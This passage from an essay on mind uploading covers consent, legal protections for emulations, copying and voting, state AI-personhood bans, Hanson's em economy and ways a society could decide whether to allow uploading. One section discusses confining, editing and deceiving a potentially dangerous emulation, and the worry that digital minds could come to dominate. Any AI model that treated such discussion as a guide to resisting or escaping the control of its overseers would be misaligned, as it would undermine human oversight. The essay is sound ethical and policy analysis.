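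Withdrawing is easy if the upload only wants to leave a study or not to be copied again. The staff have to be more careful if it asks to be switched off. The patient may have foreseen that he would wake up terrified and have signed a request to ignore any such plea for the first month. This has some merit, because people who survive a catastrophic injury sometimes want to die at first and are later glad to be alive. But if the patient guessed wrong, a month of ignored pleas would be terrible for a conscious being. It would be better to pause the upload, as the staff would pause any upload in distress, and later wake it briefly to ask again.

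The original may have second thoughts as well. After a non-destructive scan, BioDave might find it unbearable that DigiDave would remember his wedding night, and ask the clinic to delete the file. If nobody has run it yet, the clinic should agree, because there is nobody yet for deletion to harm. Once DigiDave is awake, he has a claim of his own, and BioDave no longer has the right to have him deleted.

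Suppose a clinic has destructively scanned a patient but not yet run the file, and his family has second thoughts and asks the clinic to erase it. On a psychological account of survival, erasing it would end the life of a man who went in expecting to wake up. On a bodily account, he died during the scan, and the file is a record of him. The staff don't know which account is right. Since keeping the file costs little and erasing it can't be undone, they should follow the instructions he left and keep the file until they can carry them out.

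## Setting protections before the first human upload

An upload runs on somebody else's machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy, pause, edit, isolate or delete the upload, or change its speed. Several of these things would be hard to do to a biological person, who would usually notice them. The host has these powers from the moment the upload first runs, so legislators need to set protections before then.

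Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. An upload needs computing time, and one company may be its only source. Even with an adult's mind, an upload could be about as dependent as a small child for as long as it exists.

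Chomanski asks whether anyone may create a being in this position, and answers with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar, the man considering the offer, kill the child or change its personality. Accepting would be permissible if everyone always acted justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoyed each other's suffering. Real people are mostly self-interested and often ignorant, so whether Balthasar may accept depends on what stops them from abusing the device.

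### Six powers over an upload

| Power | Possible safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Encrypt the upload, and punish unauthorised copying as kidnapping | The upload feels nothing when a thief copies it, so nobody reports the crime |
| Pause | Set a maximum length and notify somebody outside the company | A paused upload can't complain that the time is up |
| Edit | Require consent, and let a saved earlier version veto the change | An operator can edit the upload until it consents, or tamper with the saved version |
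| Change speed | Promise a number of subjective years, and let the upload choose its speed | The host controls every clock the upload can see |
| Isolate | Guarantee private contact with family, a lawyer and an inspector | The host can fake the people at the other end |
| Delete | Treat deletion as killing, and keep a backup elsewhere | The host can substitute last month's backup, which won't know that anyone is missing |

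Bostrom and Shulman propose the veto. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests encryption and tamper-resistant hardware, and thinks uploads might own the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. But encryption gives an upload little protection from its host if the host holds the key, and an upload that holds its own key can't use it while paused.

Most of the safeguards can fail because everything an upload knows about its situation reaches it through the host. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma whose makers repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world. An upload that phones its sister every Sunday might be talking to an imitation of her without knowing it, so the sister needs her own right to send an inspector to the building where the upload runs.

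### Karnofsky's protections and a bankrupt host

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a society that made good rules for uploads in time. In that society, uploads are people with full legal rights. Each starts with a prepaid contract to keep it running, if it wishes, until at least 100 years after the birth of the person it was copied from. Whoever runs it must fully inform it of its situation, get its consent before significantly changing its surroundings, and stop running it if it asks. He contrasts this with a rule that server owners may run anything they like on their servers, which would let people experiment on uploads or force them to work.

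To test his list, suppose that a clinic destructively scans a woman called Ruth when she is 60. Her contract covers 40 years, but the host goes bankrupt after 12. Running her costs $10,000 a year, and customers who paid in advance get back 10 per cent of what the host owes them. These figures are invented.

Legal personhood helps Ruth most. Without it, she would be one of the company's assets, and the administrator would look for the highest bidder, perhaps a firm that wanted an unpaid worker. As a legal person, she can't be sold, but the administrator can still sell the servers, and the buyer doesn't have to run her.

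The contract protects Ruth less than it appears to. She has a claim to 28 more years, worth $280,000, but receives only $28,000, which pays for 2.8 years. The administrator might offer to run her at a tenth of normal speed for a tenth of the cost. She would then run for 28 calendar years but experience only 2.8. The contract should therefore guarantee subjective years, and her money should be held in a separate fund that the company's creditors can't claim.

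Full information would have helped Ruth if it had included the company's accounts and she had received them while she could still move. Her right to refuse changes is worth little once a buyer will run her only if she works 16 hours a day in an empty room, because she will be switched off if she refuses. Karnofsky requires decent surroundings at the start, but legislators would have to make that minimum permanent and prevent anyone from signing it away.

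Ruth keeps her right to stop despite the bankruptcy, but if she asks to end her life because she dreads the sale, she may only want to avoid the sale. The administrator could pause her and store the file until somebody finds the money. She wouldn't feel the delay, but her daughter might grow old in the meantime.

Karnofsky's list should also include a rule about moving an emulation to a new host. If Ruth's emulation runs only on the bankrupt company's private software, no other host can take her. Before it scans anyone, the clinic should have to show that a second company can run the resulting emulation. After Ruth moves, the old disks will still contain a complete copy of her, and whoever buys the used equipment will get that copy too unless somebody wipes the disks.

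### When one person becomes a thousand

In the society Karnofsky describes, uploads may copy themselves as long as every copy gets the same guarantees. If each copy could vote, a candidate 900 votes behind could win by making a thousand copies of herself the night before the election. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either restrict the creation of such minds or modify the principle of one person, one vote.

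Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share her voting power with them. If she makes $n$ copies, each of the resulting people could have

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\text{ of a vote},$$

so a thousand copies and their original would have 1/1,001 each. To check that such limits are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether human beings would accept them in similar circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would surely restrict its use.

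Making a thousand copies of an upload share one vote seems fair at first, but less so thirty years later, when they will have different jobs, families and opinions and each will still have a thousandth of a vote because of something its original did. A thief could even reduce an upload's vote by copying it.

It would be fairer to limit the number of copies and eventually give each one a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits and a bond that would cover each new mind's needs. A legislature could add an 18-year waiting period, as for a child, but it would have to count calendar years, because an upload running at a hundred times normal speed would live through 18 subjective years in about 66 days. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, to remove the incentive to make them, though this is hard on the copies, which did nothing wrong.

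**Debts and crimes.** Karnofsky says copies owe nothing to their creators. If that also cancelled debts to other people, a man who owed $100,000 could give his savings to a copy and have himself switched off, leaving his lender with nothing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that related copies might share responsibilities too. Under a workable rule, every branch would be liable for debts from before the split, but the lender could collect only once. Each branch would be liable for its own debts after that. Crimes are harder to handle because a prison sentence, unlike a fine, can't be split between two branches that both remember committing the same fraud.

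**Property.** Two people can't both have sole use of a one-bedroom flat, so the patient should decide who gets what before the scan. Some assets are hard to divide even in principle. A thousand copies of one engineer would all know the same trade secrets, and if one sold them, the others might lose their income. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales.

If a legislature treats a destructive scan as death, the patient's property goes to the heirs and the upload wakes up with nothing. If it doesn't, the family may have to wait centuries for an inheritance. Either rule can work if the patient knows which one applies.

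**Marriage.** A wife agreed to marry one man, so after a non-destructive scan, the simplest rule is that she stays married to the original. After a destructive scan, she is either a widow who may remarry or the wife of an upload. Since nobody knows whether her husband survived, the law could let the couple choose beforehand whether the marriage continues, but it shouldn't bind her to the upload if she objects.

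### Deleting and stealing copies

A company that runs 50 copies of Ruth might argue that deleting one of them kills nobody, because Ruth is still there. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also warn that companies would have a strong economic reason to erase "obsolete" minds, since fully grown replacements would be available immediately.

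In Emma's case, Bradley and Saad regard the deleted copies as distinct people whom their makers wrongfully destroyed. They don't think backups solve the problem. Somebody would have to decide how often to save her and what would eventually happen to the saved versions. Running a saved version may also create another person whom the company will mistreat.

Legislators can write a sensible rule without settling what a person is. A running copy that asks to continue has a view about its own future, so deleting it should count as killing even if 49 other copies are still running. When sentencing, courts could consider how long the copy had lived separately, since after ten years it may have children of its own.

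Employers might try to avoid the rule by hiring uploads who agree to copy themselves, let the copies work for an hour and then have them deleted. But a copy may want to live when the hour is up. Since a conscious upload may withdraw its consent, the employer should have to set aside enough money to keep every copy running. That would make most of these jobs too expensive to offer, which is probably a good thing.

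Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping or human trafficking. Unlike kidnapping, piracy leaves the original at home, possibly without ever knowing about it. The victim is the copy, a new person who remembers a free life and wakes up in the thief's computer. The police can't return her to her family like a missing person, because the original is still there. They also may not delete her as stolen property. She will need her own running contract, paid for by the thief if he has the money and by the public if he doesn't.

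Finding stolen uploads would mean searching private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access, which would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories. Anyone could examine its code. This could protect privacy well if the government ran only the published code, but a government that cheated could read the thoughts of every upload in the country. Criminals might also use encryption to keep the inspector out.

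### Who should enforce the rules

Chomanski doubts that a central authority would protect uploads well, because its staff would be no better than the people they supervised. Companies could influence an office that issued licences. Inspectors might do no better than child protection services, and he cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being. Ethics boards already review research on humans and animals, but scholars have no workable way to measure how well these boards work. Voters could object to bad rules, but most know little about policy and might not care much about uploads.

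He would prefer to make it easy for uploads to leave. Uploads that earned money could pay private agencies to protect them. The agencies would compete on price and quality, and would look out for neglected uploads because each would be a possible customer. Uploads could also choose their citizenship, so countries would treat them well to collect their taxes. With several protectors to choose from, an upload would be less vulnerable in Vrousalis's sense, because no single protector could exploit its need for protection.

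The idea is attractive, but Chomanski cites research only on the failures of central authorities, not on how competing agencies would perform, and he calls his own proposals schematic. Competition also requires customers who can compare agencies and switch between them. A host that isolates an upload can keep it from learning that other agencies exist, and a badly damaged upload can't earn the fee. Healthy uploads might not be able to afford it either. Shulman and Bostrom note that if companies keep making digital workers as long as it is profitable, wages could fall to the bare cost of running them. Countries might instead compete for the server companies' taxes by promising not to interfere with them.

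A good agency might have moved Ruth before her host collapsed, but only if a court could force the host to hand over her file. The most promising arrangement is for a public authority to guarantee a few things, such as outside contact and the right to move, while agencies compete to provide the rest.

Because emulated animals can't hire anyone, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse but also, as he admits, a reason to hope for it. Companies that insured the laboratories might help limit this problem.

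### Confining or editing an upload to protect others

An upload could also be dangerous to other people. One that ran a thousand times faster than a brain and could copy itself might do enormous harm if it turned to crime. Bradley and Saad ask how far such dangers would justify controlling an emulation.

Emma's makers build her by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an upload of any particular person. They then spend millions of subjective years adjusting her until she is useful and safe. They delete her rebellious thoughts, use fear and anxiety to discourage other thoughts, erase her memory and block her attempts to escape. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this treatment, including brainwashing, confinement and the deliberate stunting of her abilities. They think the makers would have to justify themselves even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that her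 interests mattered as much as a human's, because there are so many copies of her and they undergo so much.

Bradley and Saad argue that the makers cannot justify destroying a copy as self-defence, because she poses no immediate threat. They compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their abilities. The makers also created the danger themselves. If every company justifies going ahead by saying that a less scrupulous one would otherwise get there first, they bring about the race they fear. The makers cannot rely on Emma's consent either, because they have to shape her mind before she can give it and deceive her while they do so.

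These arguments are convincing in Emma's case, but they apply less directly to an upload like Ruth. She arrives with a settled character and 60 years of known behaviour, so nobody needs to build her values by trial and error.

Bradley and Saad also say that confining Emma wrongs her because she is innocent, however much freedom she has inside. This is too strict as a general rule. Doctors may quarantine an innocent person with a dangerous infection if the danger is real, the confinement is short and nothing gentler would work. An upload's confinement could meet the same conditions and be reviewed regularly by someone who doesn't work for the host. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, which they could receive once the danger has passed.

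Gentler measures will often work. The authorities could keep an upload at human speed, refuse it permission to copy itself, or limit its access to networks. Running Ruth at human speed leaves her with every ability she had before the scan, so it is hard to call that stunting.

Forced editing is much harder to defend than confinement. A prisoner may come out and resume his old life, but an upload whose loyalties have been altered may never want the old ones back. Bostrom and Shulman warn against early changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They suggest letting a saved earlier version veto changes, but this wouldn't make forced edits possible, since the earlier version would presumably refuse. If an upload is too dangerous to run even in confinement, pausing it protects everyone without changing who it is, though the pause should have a review date.

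### What existing law covers

No legislature appears to have written a law for uploads, so a court deciding Ruth's case would have to apply laws made for other purposes.

The main US federal rule on human research defines a human subject as a living individual about whom researchers gather information. It would cover a volunteer undergoing a non-destructive scan, but it doesn't clearly cover the resulting upload or a scan of someone who had already died. The philosopher John Basl, quoted by Chomanski, observes that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. The Animal Welfare Act excludes laboratory rats and mice, so it probably wouldn't protect an emulated mouse even if a judge ruled that the emulation counted as a mouse.

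Some American states have passed laws that might deny uploads legal personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states that have considered denying personhood or consciousness to AI since 2022, and four that have passed such laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The legislators weren't thinking about uploads. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho representative behind the first of these laws warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots.

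**Idaho.** Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The section doesn't define artificial intelligence, so Ruth's lawyer could argue that her intelligence is a human being's, copied instead of designed. He could add that she is asking to keep the personhood she had before the scan, not to be granted it. The other side would reply that she is a program running on an inanimate object.

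Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* is broader because it says government bodies may not grant or "recognize" legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The ban on recognition undermines the argument that Ruth is only keeping the personhood she already had. The law's list of excluded entities ends with "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". The bill as introduced, Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens" and doesn't define artificial intelligence. A court would have to decide whether software can belong to a species.

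Tennessee's law is the most likely to exclude an upload. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025), the bill became law in April 2026, and the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". Once uploaded, Ruth would find it very hard to show that she was none of these, so she could lose the right to sue the Nashville clinic that uploaded her.

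Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reports that North Dakota's ban on legal personhood for AI became law in April 2023. The ban would apply to an upload only if a court classed the upload as AI.

Other bills go further. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes proposals in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from marrying or owning property. A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates its objection that they close the question permanently. But an upload that couldn't vote or sue would need other people to campaign for the repeal.

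*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to, and for now none should. A state could accept this and still protect Ruth by excluding emulations of particular human brains from its definition of artificial intelligence. It would also have to give her the right kind of personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood of corporations from the personhood of beings with fundamental rights that nobody may take away. A corporation's owners can dissolve it when it stops being useful, so corporate personhood wouldn't protect Ruth from deletion.

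Until the law changes, a patient could put money and hardware into a trust while he is still legally a person, and instruct the trustees to keep his upload running, much as people leave money for the care of a pet. The trustees could hold the host to its contract and pay to move the upload if the host failed. But if the trustees neglected their duties, the upload would have to find a human willing to take them to court.

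## Deciding as a society whether to allow uploading

Laws could protect Ruth once she was running, but legislators would still have to decide whether to let clinics upload anyone. A simple argument for leaving the choice to individuals is that adults may already climb dangerous mountains and refuse life-saving treatment, and a patient who uploads seems to risk only himself.

But his decision also affects people who would never upload. An employer can copy the uploaded worker a million times, and those copies will compete with everyone else for work and power.

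### An economy of copies

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), is the most detailed forecast of what would follow. Hanson calls a brain emulation an *em*. He assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then uses standard economics to work out the consequences.

In his scenario, an employer trains one upload for a job and copies it onto blank hardware, and each copy starts work with the same skills and memories. Hanson explained to Gizmodo what this would do to pay. In symbols, the wage for a type of job would fall to

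$$w=h+\frac{t}{n}+e,$$

where $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one upload, $t$ is the cost of training an upload for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $e$ is whatever extra pay it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $500,000 to train a surgeon. If 10,000 copies share the bill, that is $50 each. If the hardware for one of them costs $5,000 a year, a hospital will soon pay little more than that, and no biological surgeon could live on it.

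Hanson calls such wages *Malthusian*, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. An essay at Econlib points out that this model has failed for biological people for centuries but would apply to minds that people could copy like software.

Nearly everyone could refuse to upload and still lose their wages. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time clinics have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. A thousand people are about one in eight million of the world's population.

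Most of the pay would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. These copies might work 12 hours of each subjective day, typically at about a thousand times human speed. Most would be temporary and end after a short task. Hanson thinks they would see ending this way as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as dying. He adds that they would be poor only in income, since uploads needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

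Biological people couldn't earn wages and would live on investments, as retirees do. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, so biological people's total wealth would grow fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrank. If the economy doubled once a month and an investment kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no investments would still have nothing, and could no longer earn money by working.

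All this depends on employers needing uploads. Hanson assumed that when uploads arrived, other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human abilities. As of late 2026, that looks unlikely, because AI systems already do much skilled work and nobody has emulated even a worm. If these systems take the jobs first, there may be little work left for uploads.

A critic at Econlib (2016) doubts Hanson's account of uploads' love lives and religion, which Hanson bases on an analogy with ordinary people. The critic expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson also expects workaholics, but thinks they would tend to be married, religious and agreeable, because such people are more productive. In either case, employers would decide what most of the population was like.

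### Baum's case for caution

In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum discusses the book and argues that Hanson is too optimistic. If uploads are much cleverer than biological people, he expects them to find a way to take the investment income as well. Biological people would then die out unless the uploads gave them some welfare.

Hanson compares biological people to today's retirees, whom others rarely kill or rob. But today's workers expect to be old one day, and retirees can vote, which weakens the comparison. Uploads would also retire in Hanson's world, though, since he thinks minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. Retired uploads would run slowly and cheaply, and would need courts that protect slow people with savings. That would give uploads a selfish reason to respect property, especially if they share laws and institutions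 with biological people, as Hanson recommends. Even so, many legal systems have protected one group's property and not another's.

Another critical post at Econlib accepts that biological people would be immensely prosperous in Hanson's scenario, but estimates that only about 2 per cent of the book is about their lives. Hanson therefore says little about the people who would be voting on whether to allow it.

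Baum also worries about new dangers. Hanson expects uploads to crowd into a few enormous cities, where a few big bombs could destroy the whole population. But he also calculates that uploads could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, and copies stored far away would survive the bombing if someone was left to restart them. Baum allows that uploads might be better than people at dealing with climate change and nuclear weapons. He calls the balance of risks murky, which seems right, and recommends extreme caution.

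### Uploading because others have

Someone who would prefer that nobody uploaded may still have a reason to upload. Suppose two engineers, Mia and Tom, compete for the same clients. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for them, after allowing for the chance that the scan kills them.

| | Tom refuses | Tom uploads |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia refuses** | Mia 3, Tom 3 | Mia 0, Tom 4 |
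| **Mia uploads** | Mia 4, Tom 0 | Mia 1, Tom 1 |

If Tom refuses, Mia gets 4 by uploading and 3 by refusing. If Tom uploads, she gets 1 by uploading and 0 by refusing. Whatever Tom does, Mia does better by uploading, and the same is true for him. So they both upload and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both refusing. Nobody has deceived them and neither has made a mistake, but a law against uploading would leave both better off.

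The result changes if Mia and Tom care more about their biological lives, so that being the only one to upload is worth 2 instead of 4. Each will then refuse as long as the other does, so a promise they both trust is enough to keep both from uploading. A society in that position might need only to reassure people that few others were uploading. Someone convinced that uploading is death won't do it for any wage, so competition would favour people who think they would survive, whether or not they are right.

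In Hanson's economy, Mia might upload and still lose her job. If most wages go to copies of the best 1,000 people, she would take the risk and then have to compete with 50,000 copies of a better engineer. People would feel real pressure to upload, but most would be wrong to think it would save their jobs, and a government could at least warn them.

Governments face the same temptation. Hanson expects the first cities that support uploads to gain an advantage. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky predicts that digital people's numbers and speed would make them the dominant political and military power. Every government might prefer a world without uploads and still fear being the last to allow them. A minimum wage for uploads would run into a similar problem, because employers could move the work to a country without one.

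A treaty could help if governments could check that others were keeping it. Hanson thinks that only strong global coordination could stop people from copying uploads, and that this would need surveillance that is hard to manage, because copying requires only spare hardware. A treaty against scanning human brains should be easier to enforce, because scanning requires a specialised laboratory and a lot of time.

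### A civilisation that feels nothing

Baum's greatest fear is that uploads might replace biological people and not be conscious. They would go on working, marrying and writing songs without feeling anything. Karnofsky thinks faithful copies would be conscious, but says that even unconscious ones could be enormously productive and could try to spread through space and build lasting societies around their values.

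This could happen without any violence. For example, a woman might upload because her uploaded friends all say they are happy, and her children might follow her. People who are still biological can worry about whether the uploads feel anything. After the last of them has died or uploaded, the uploads would still study consciousness, and would presumably conclude that they were conscious even if they felt nothing.

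Functionalists reply that a civilisation of faithful emulations would be conscious, so there is nothing to fear. But a functionalist who is 90 per cent sure still has to accept a 10 per cent chance of losing everything that makes life worth living. Having many emulations doesn't spread the risk, because if one lacks consciousness, all of them probably do.

Keeping a large biological population would insure against the possibility that uploads feel nothing. In that case, conscious people would still exist, and might live very well on the uploads' work. That could even be better than a world in which nobody had invented uploading. But the biological people would have to keep enough land, energy and political power to survive, and Baum doubts they could.

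People who simply want as much happiness as possible would find this insurance expensive. Recall Shulman and Bostrom's supposition that the energy needed for one human being could run 120 digital minds. If energy is the limit, and conscious uploads would be as happy as people, replacing human beings produces more expected happiness whenever the chance $p$ that uploads are conscious satisfies

$$120\,p>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{120}.$$

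So this rule could recommend replacing everyone even if it was 99 per cent certain that nobody would be left to feel anything. Most people would reject that, with good reason, because the loss would be permanent and the people already alive have claims that possible uploads don't.

Few people will welcome an unfeeling civilisation just because it would contain no suffering, since the same reasoning would favour painlessly killing everyone now. But a civilisation of conscious, miserable uploads would be worse than an unconscious one. Baum mentions that uploads' emotions might be less positive than ours, and competition could push them that way even if the first uploads were content. Hanson doesn't expect uploads to lose any major human capacity completely, but he thinks they may become less inclined towards art, sex and parenting.

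### Six ways to decide

The table compares six ways in which a society could make the decision.

| Method | Who decides | Who is left out | What happens to disagreement about consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liberty | Each adult, for himself | People who lose work to his copies, and the copies | Each person acts on his own view |
| Market | Customers and investors | People who can't pay, and uploads, who are the product | It counts only if it affects sales |
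| Expert licensing | A regulator's scientists and doctors | The general public, and uploads | The outcome depends on which experts the regulator appoints |
| Citizens' panel | Randomly selected citizens | Everyone else, and uploads unless somebody speaks for them | The panel chooses precautions without settling it |
| Referendum | All voters | Children, foreigners and uploads | The majority's opinion wins |
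| Moratorium | The governments that agree to it | Patients who die waiting, and uploads who might have lived | Everyone waits for better evidence |

**Personal liberty.** Sandberg defends *morphological freedom*, a person's right to change his own body as he wishes and not to have changes forced on him. This protects Mia from a government that wants her to upload, but not from clients who will hire only uploads. A defender could reply that people have always lost jobs to new technology, and that governments should give her an income instead of banning Tom's upload. That answers the complaint about wages, but not the worry that uploads might replace conscious people. A right to change one's own body also doesn't obviously include a right to create a thousand other workers, so somebody who believes in morphological freedom could still support strict limits on copying.

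Markets supply what people will pay for, and unconscious uploads might sell as well as conscious ones. Hanson suggests a different use of markets, the *decision market*, in which speculators bet on what will happen if a government makes a particular decision. Legislators could then compare the predicted wages with and without uploading. But bets can be settled only if somebody can check the result, and nobody could establish that uploads were conscious. A decision market therefore couldn't help legislators judge the largest risk, that uploads would not be conscious.

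**Expert licensing.** A regulator could treat uploading like a new drug and require evidence that it is safe and effective. Neuroscientists can judge whether a scan missed too many synapses, but they have no special authority on whether the upload is conscious or is the same person as the patient. A committee of functionalists might approve a procedure that a committee of biological theorists would call killing. It would be more honest for the regulator to certify only fidelity and leave others to decide whether to allow uploading.

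**Citizens' panels.** Birch would have a randomly selected group of citizens hear the experts and recommend proportionate precautions. The members would only have to decide what burdens the risk justified, without choosing a theory of consciousness. Unlike most voters, they could question a dying patient and an engineer who expected to lose her job. The organisers could still influence the result by choosing which experts to call.

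A panel could also hear from someone who represents future uploads. People who plan to upload are the obvious candidates, since their uploads would remember testifying. But they are likely to be optimists, so the panel should also appoint someone to speak for uploads that go wrong.

A national referendum would give the decision the most authority, but the healthy majority of voters could use it to deny dying patients their last chance. Voters can change a "no" at the next referendum, but a "yes" is harder to reverse because uploaded people will fight any attempt to undo it and may have votes of their own, however the law counts copies. A country could therefore reasonably require more than a bare majority before allowing uploading.

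**Moratorium.** In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on what he calls *synthetic phenomenology*. It would ban research that directly aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that machines might suffer in ways nobody recognised, and that people could copy those machines in huge numbers before anyone understood what was wrong.

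The proposal only partly fits uploading, because it concerns experience and not wages or survival. It would clearly stop a team that hoped to make a conscious upload. But a company that sincerely believed its emulations felt nothing could claim it wasn't knowingly risking anything, and that company might be the one to bring about Baum's worst case. Governments could close the gap by banning all emulations of whole human brains, whatever their makers believed about consciousness.

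Governments could combine several of these methods. They could agree by treaty to ban human emulations until a citizens' panel had set conditions for lifting the ban. A regulator would then check how accurately each clinic copies minds, and adults could decide whether to apply. This would use experts where they know most and leave the final choice to the person being uploaded. It would still fail patients who died before the panel finished its work.

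### What people think of uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), psychologists Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues asked 268 Americans online, 381 visitors to a Finnish library and 303 members of Finnish student associations to judge an imaginary case. In the basic version of the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements such as that he had acted in a morally correct way or that he should be punished.

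People who liked science fiction were more approving, while those who valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more critical. Together, these traits explained only about 9 per cent of the variation among the students. It made no detectable difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. But only 160 people took part in that comparison, about 40 for each version, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

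Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, and conclude that people see uploading as extending life rather than ending it. But they describe high scores on their suicide scale as meaning greater approval of suicide, which casts doubt on the finding. If that description is correct, people who condemned suicide were less accepting of uploading.

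A later paper from the same group, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), reports the average approval among 1,007 native English speakers who read a similar story.

| Belief about life after death | People | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is some form of it | 340 | 3.91 |

The overall average is about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. About two-thirds of participants called themselves atheists or agnostics, so a more religious country would probably approve less. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved a little less.

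*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) used the same 1,007 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It tested the fear that uploading would appeal most to callous people, who might then abuse the power it gave them. Approval was higher among people with Machiavellian traits, who agreed with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". The researchers also predicted a link with psychopathy but didn't find one. The link with Machiavellian traits is some reason to screen the first volunteers, but most people who approve aren't Machiavellian, and approving of a fictional scientist is different from wanting to upload.

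None of these studies shows how people would vote on uploading. In the story, the procedure works, the scientist wakes up, and he risks only himself. Voters would have to consider that uploading might kill the patient, produce something that feels nothing, and put their neighbours out of work.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports surveys by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation. The surveys, run in 2021 and 2023, were nationally representative of Americans and drew 3,500 responses in all. In 2021, exact digital copies of human brains, the kind of mind uploading would produce, scored highest for moral concern among the kinds of AI listed, at 3.33 out of 5. Concern for the welfare of AI in general rose between 2021 and 2023.

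Many Americans would still prefer that nobody created such minds. In the 2021 survey, about 58 per cent supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, and about 63 per cent supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans. People can consistently want to prevent uploads and to protect any that exist. In a further survey for the institute, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found that attitudes to AI seemed to form two clusters, one about risk and the other about morality. A referendum with a single question would force voters to give one answer covering both.

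### Whether to slow the underlying science

Nobody can upload a person until neuroscience and brain imaging have advanced a long way. Baum asks whether governments should slow these fields down until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea. He sees a case for doing so, but points out in Scientific American that the same research helps medicine, and that imaging also helps monitor pollution and find landmines. He concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the risks for now, though governments may eventually need to restrict some lines of work.

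Slower brain research would set medicine back a great deal. Roughly 10 million people develop dementia every year, so a five-year delay to a drug that could prevent one case in ten would lead to about 5 million avoidable cases. Research on epilepsy, strokes and depression would suffer too. These losses would begin within years, while Baum himself thinks uploading is probably several decades or centuries away.

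Hanson recommends speeding up cell modelling, one of the fields that Baum considers slowing. Uploading needs fast computers, good scans and accurate models of how cells behave, and Hanson thinks it matters which arrives last. If computers arrive last, everyone can watch prices fall and prepare, and many organisations will be ready at about the same time. If scans arrive last, people will still see uploading coming, but few will be able to do it at first. If cell models arrive last, one team might suddenly solve the remaining problem and gain a huge lead before anyone else has made plans, which is presumably why Hanson wants to speed up that field.

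Cell models seem likely to be ready last, after scans and computers. Researchers still can't reproduce the worm's brain activity from its wiring, whereas computers can already run as many crude neurons as a human brain has, though slowly. But if cell models are holding uploading back, faster progress on them would also bring uploading closer. Society would gain more warning only if cell models improved so much that scans or computers became the obstacle instead. Requiring teams to publish their progress would give some warning without speeding up uploading.

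A narrower restriction would avoid most of the damage to medicine. Governments could allow brain research but forbid anyone to run an emulation of a whole human brain without permission. A company testing an epilepsy drug could still use a model of a small piece of tissue.

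## Adopting uploading in stages: what it would reveal and what it would cost

A society that decides to allow uploading doesn't have to open it to everyone on the first day. It could admit a few people, study what happened to them, and review the results before admitting more. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. If uploading everyone turns out to be a mistake, nobody may be able to undo it.
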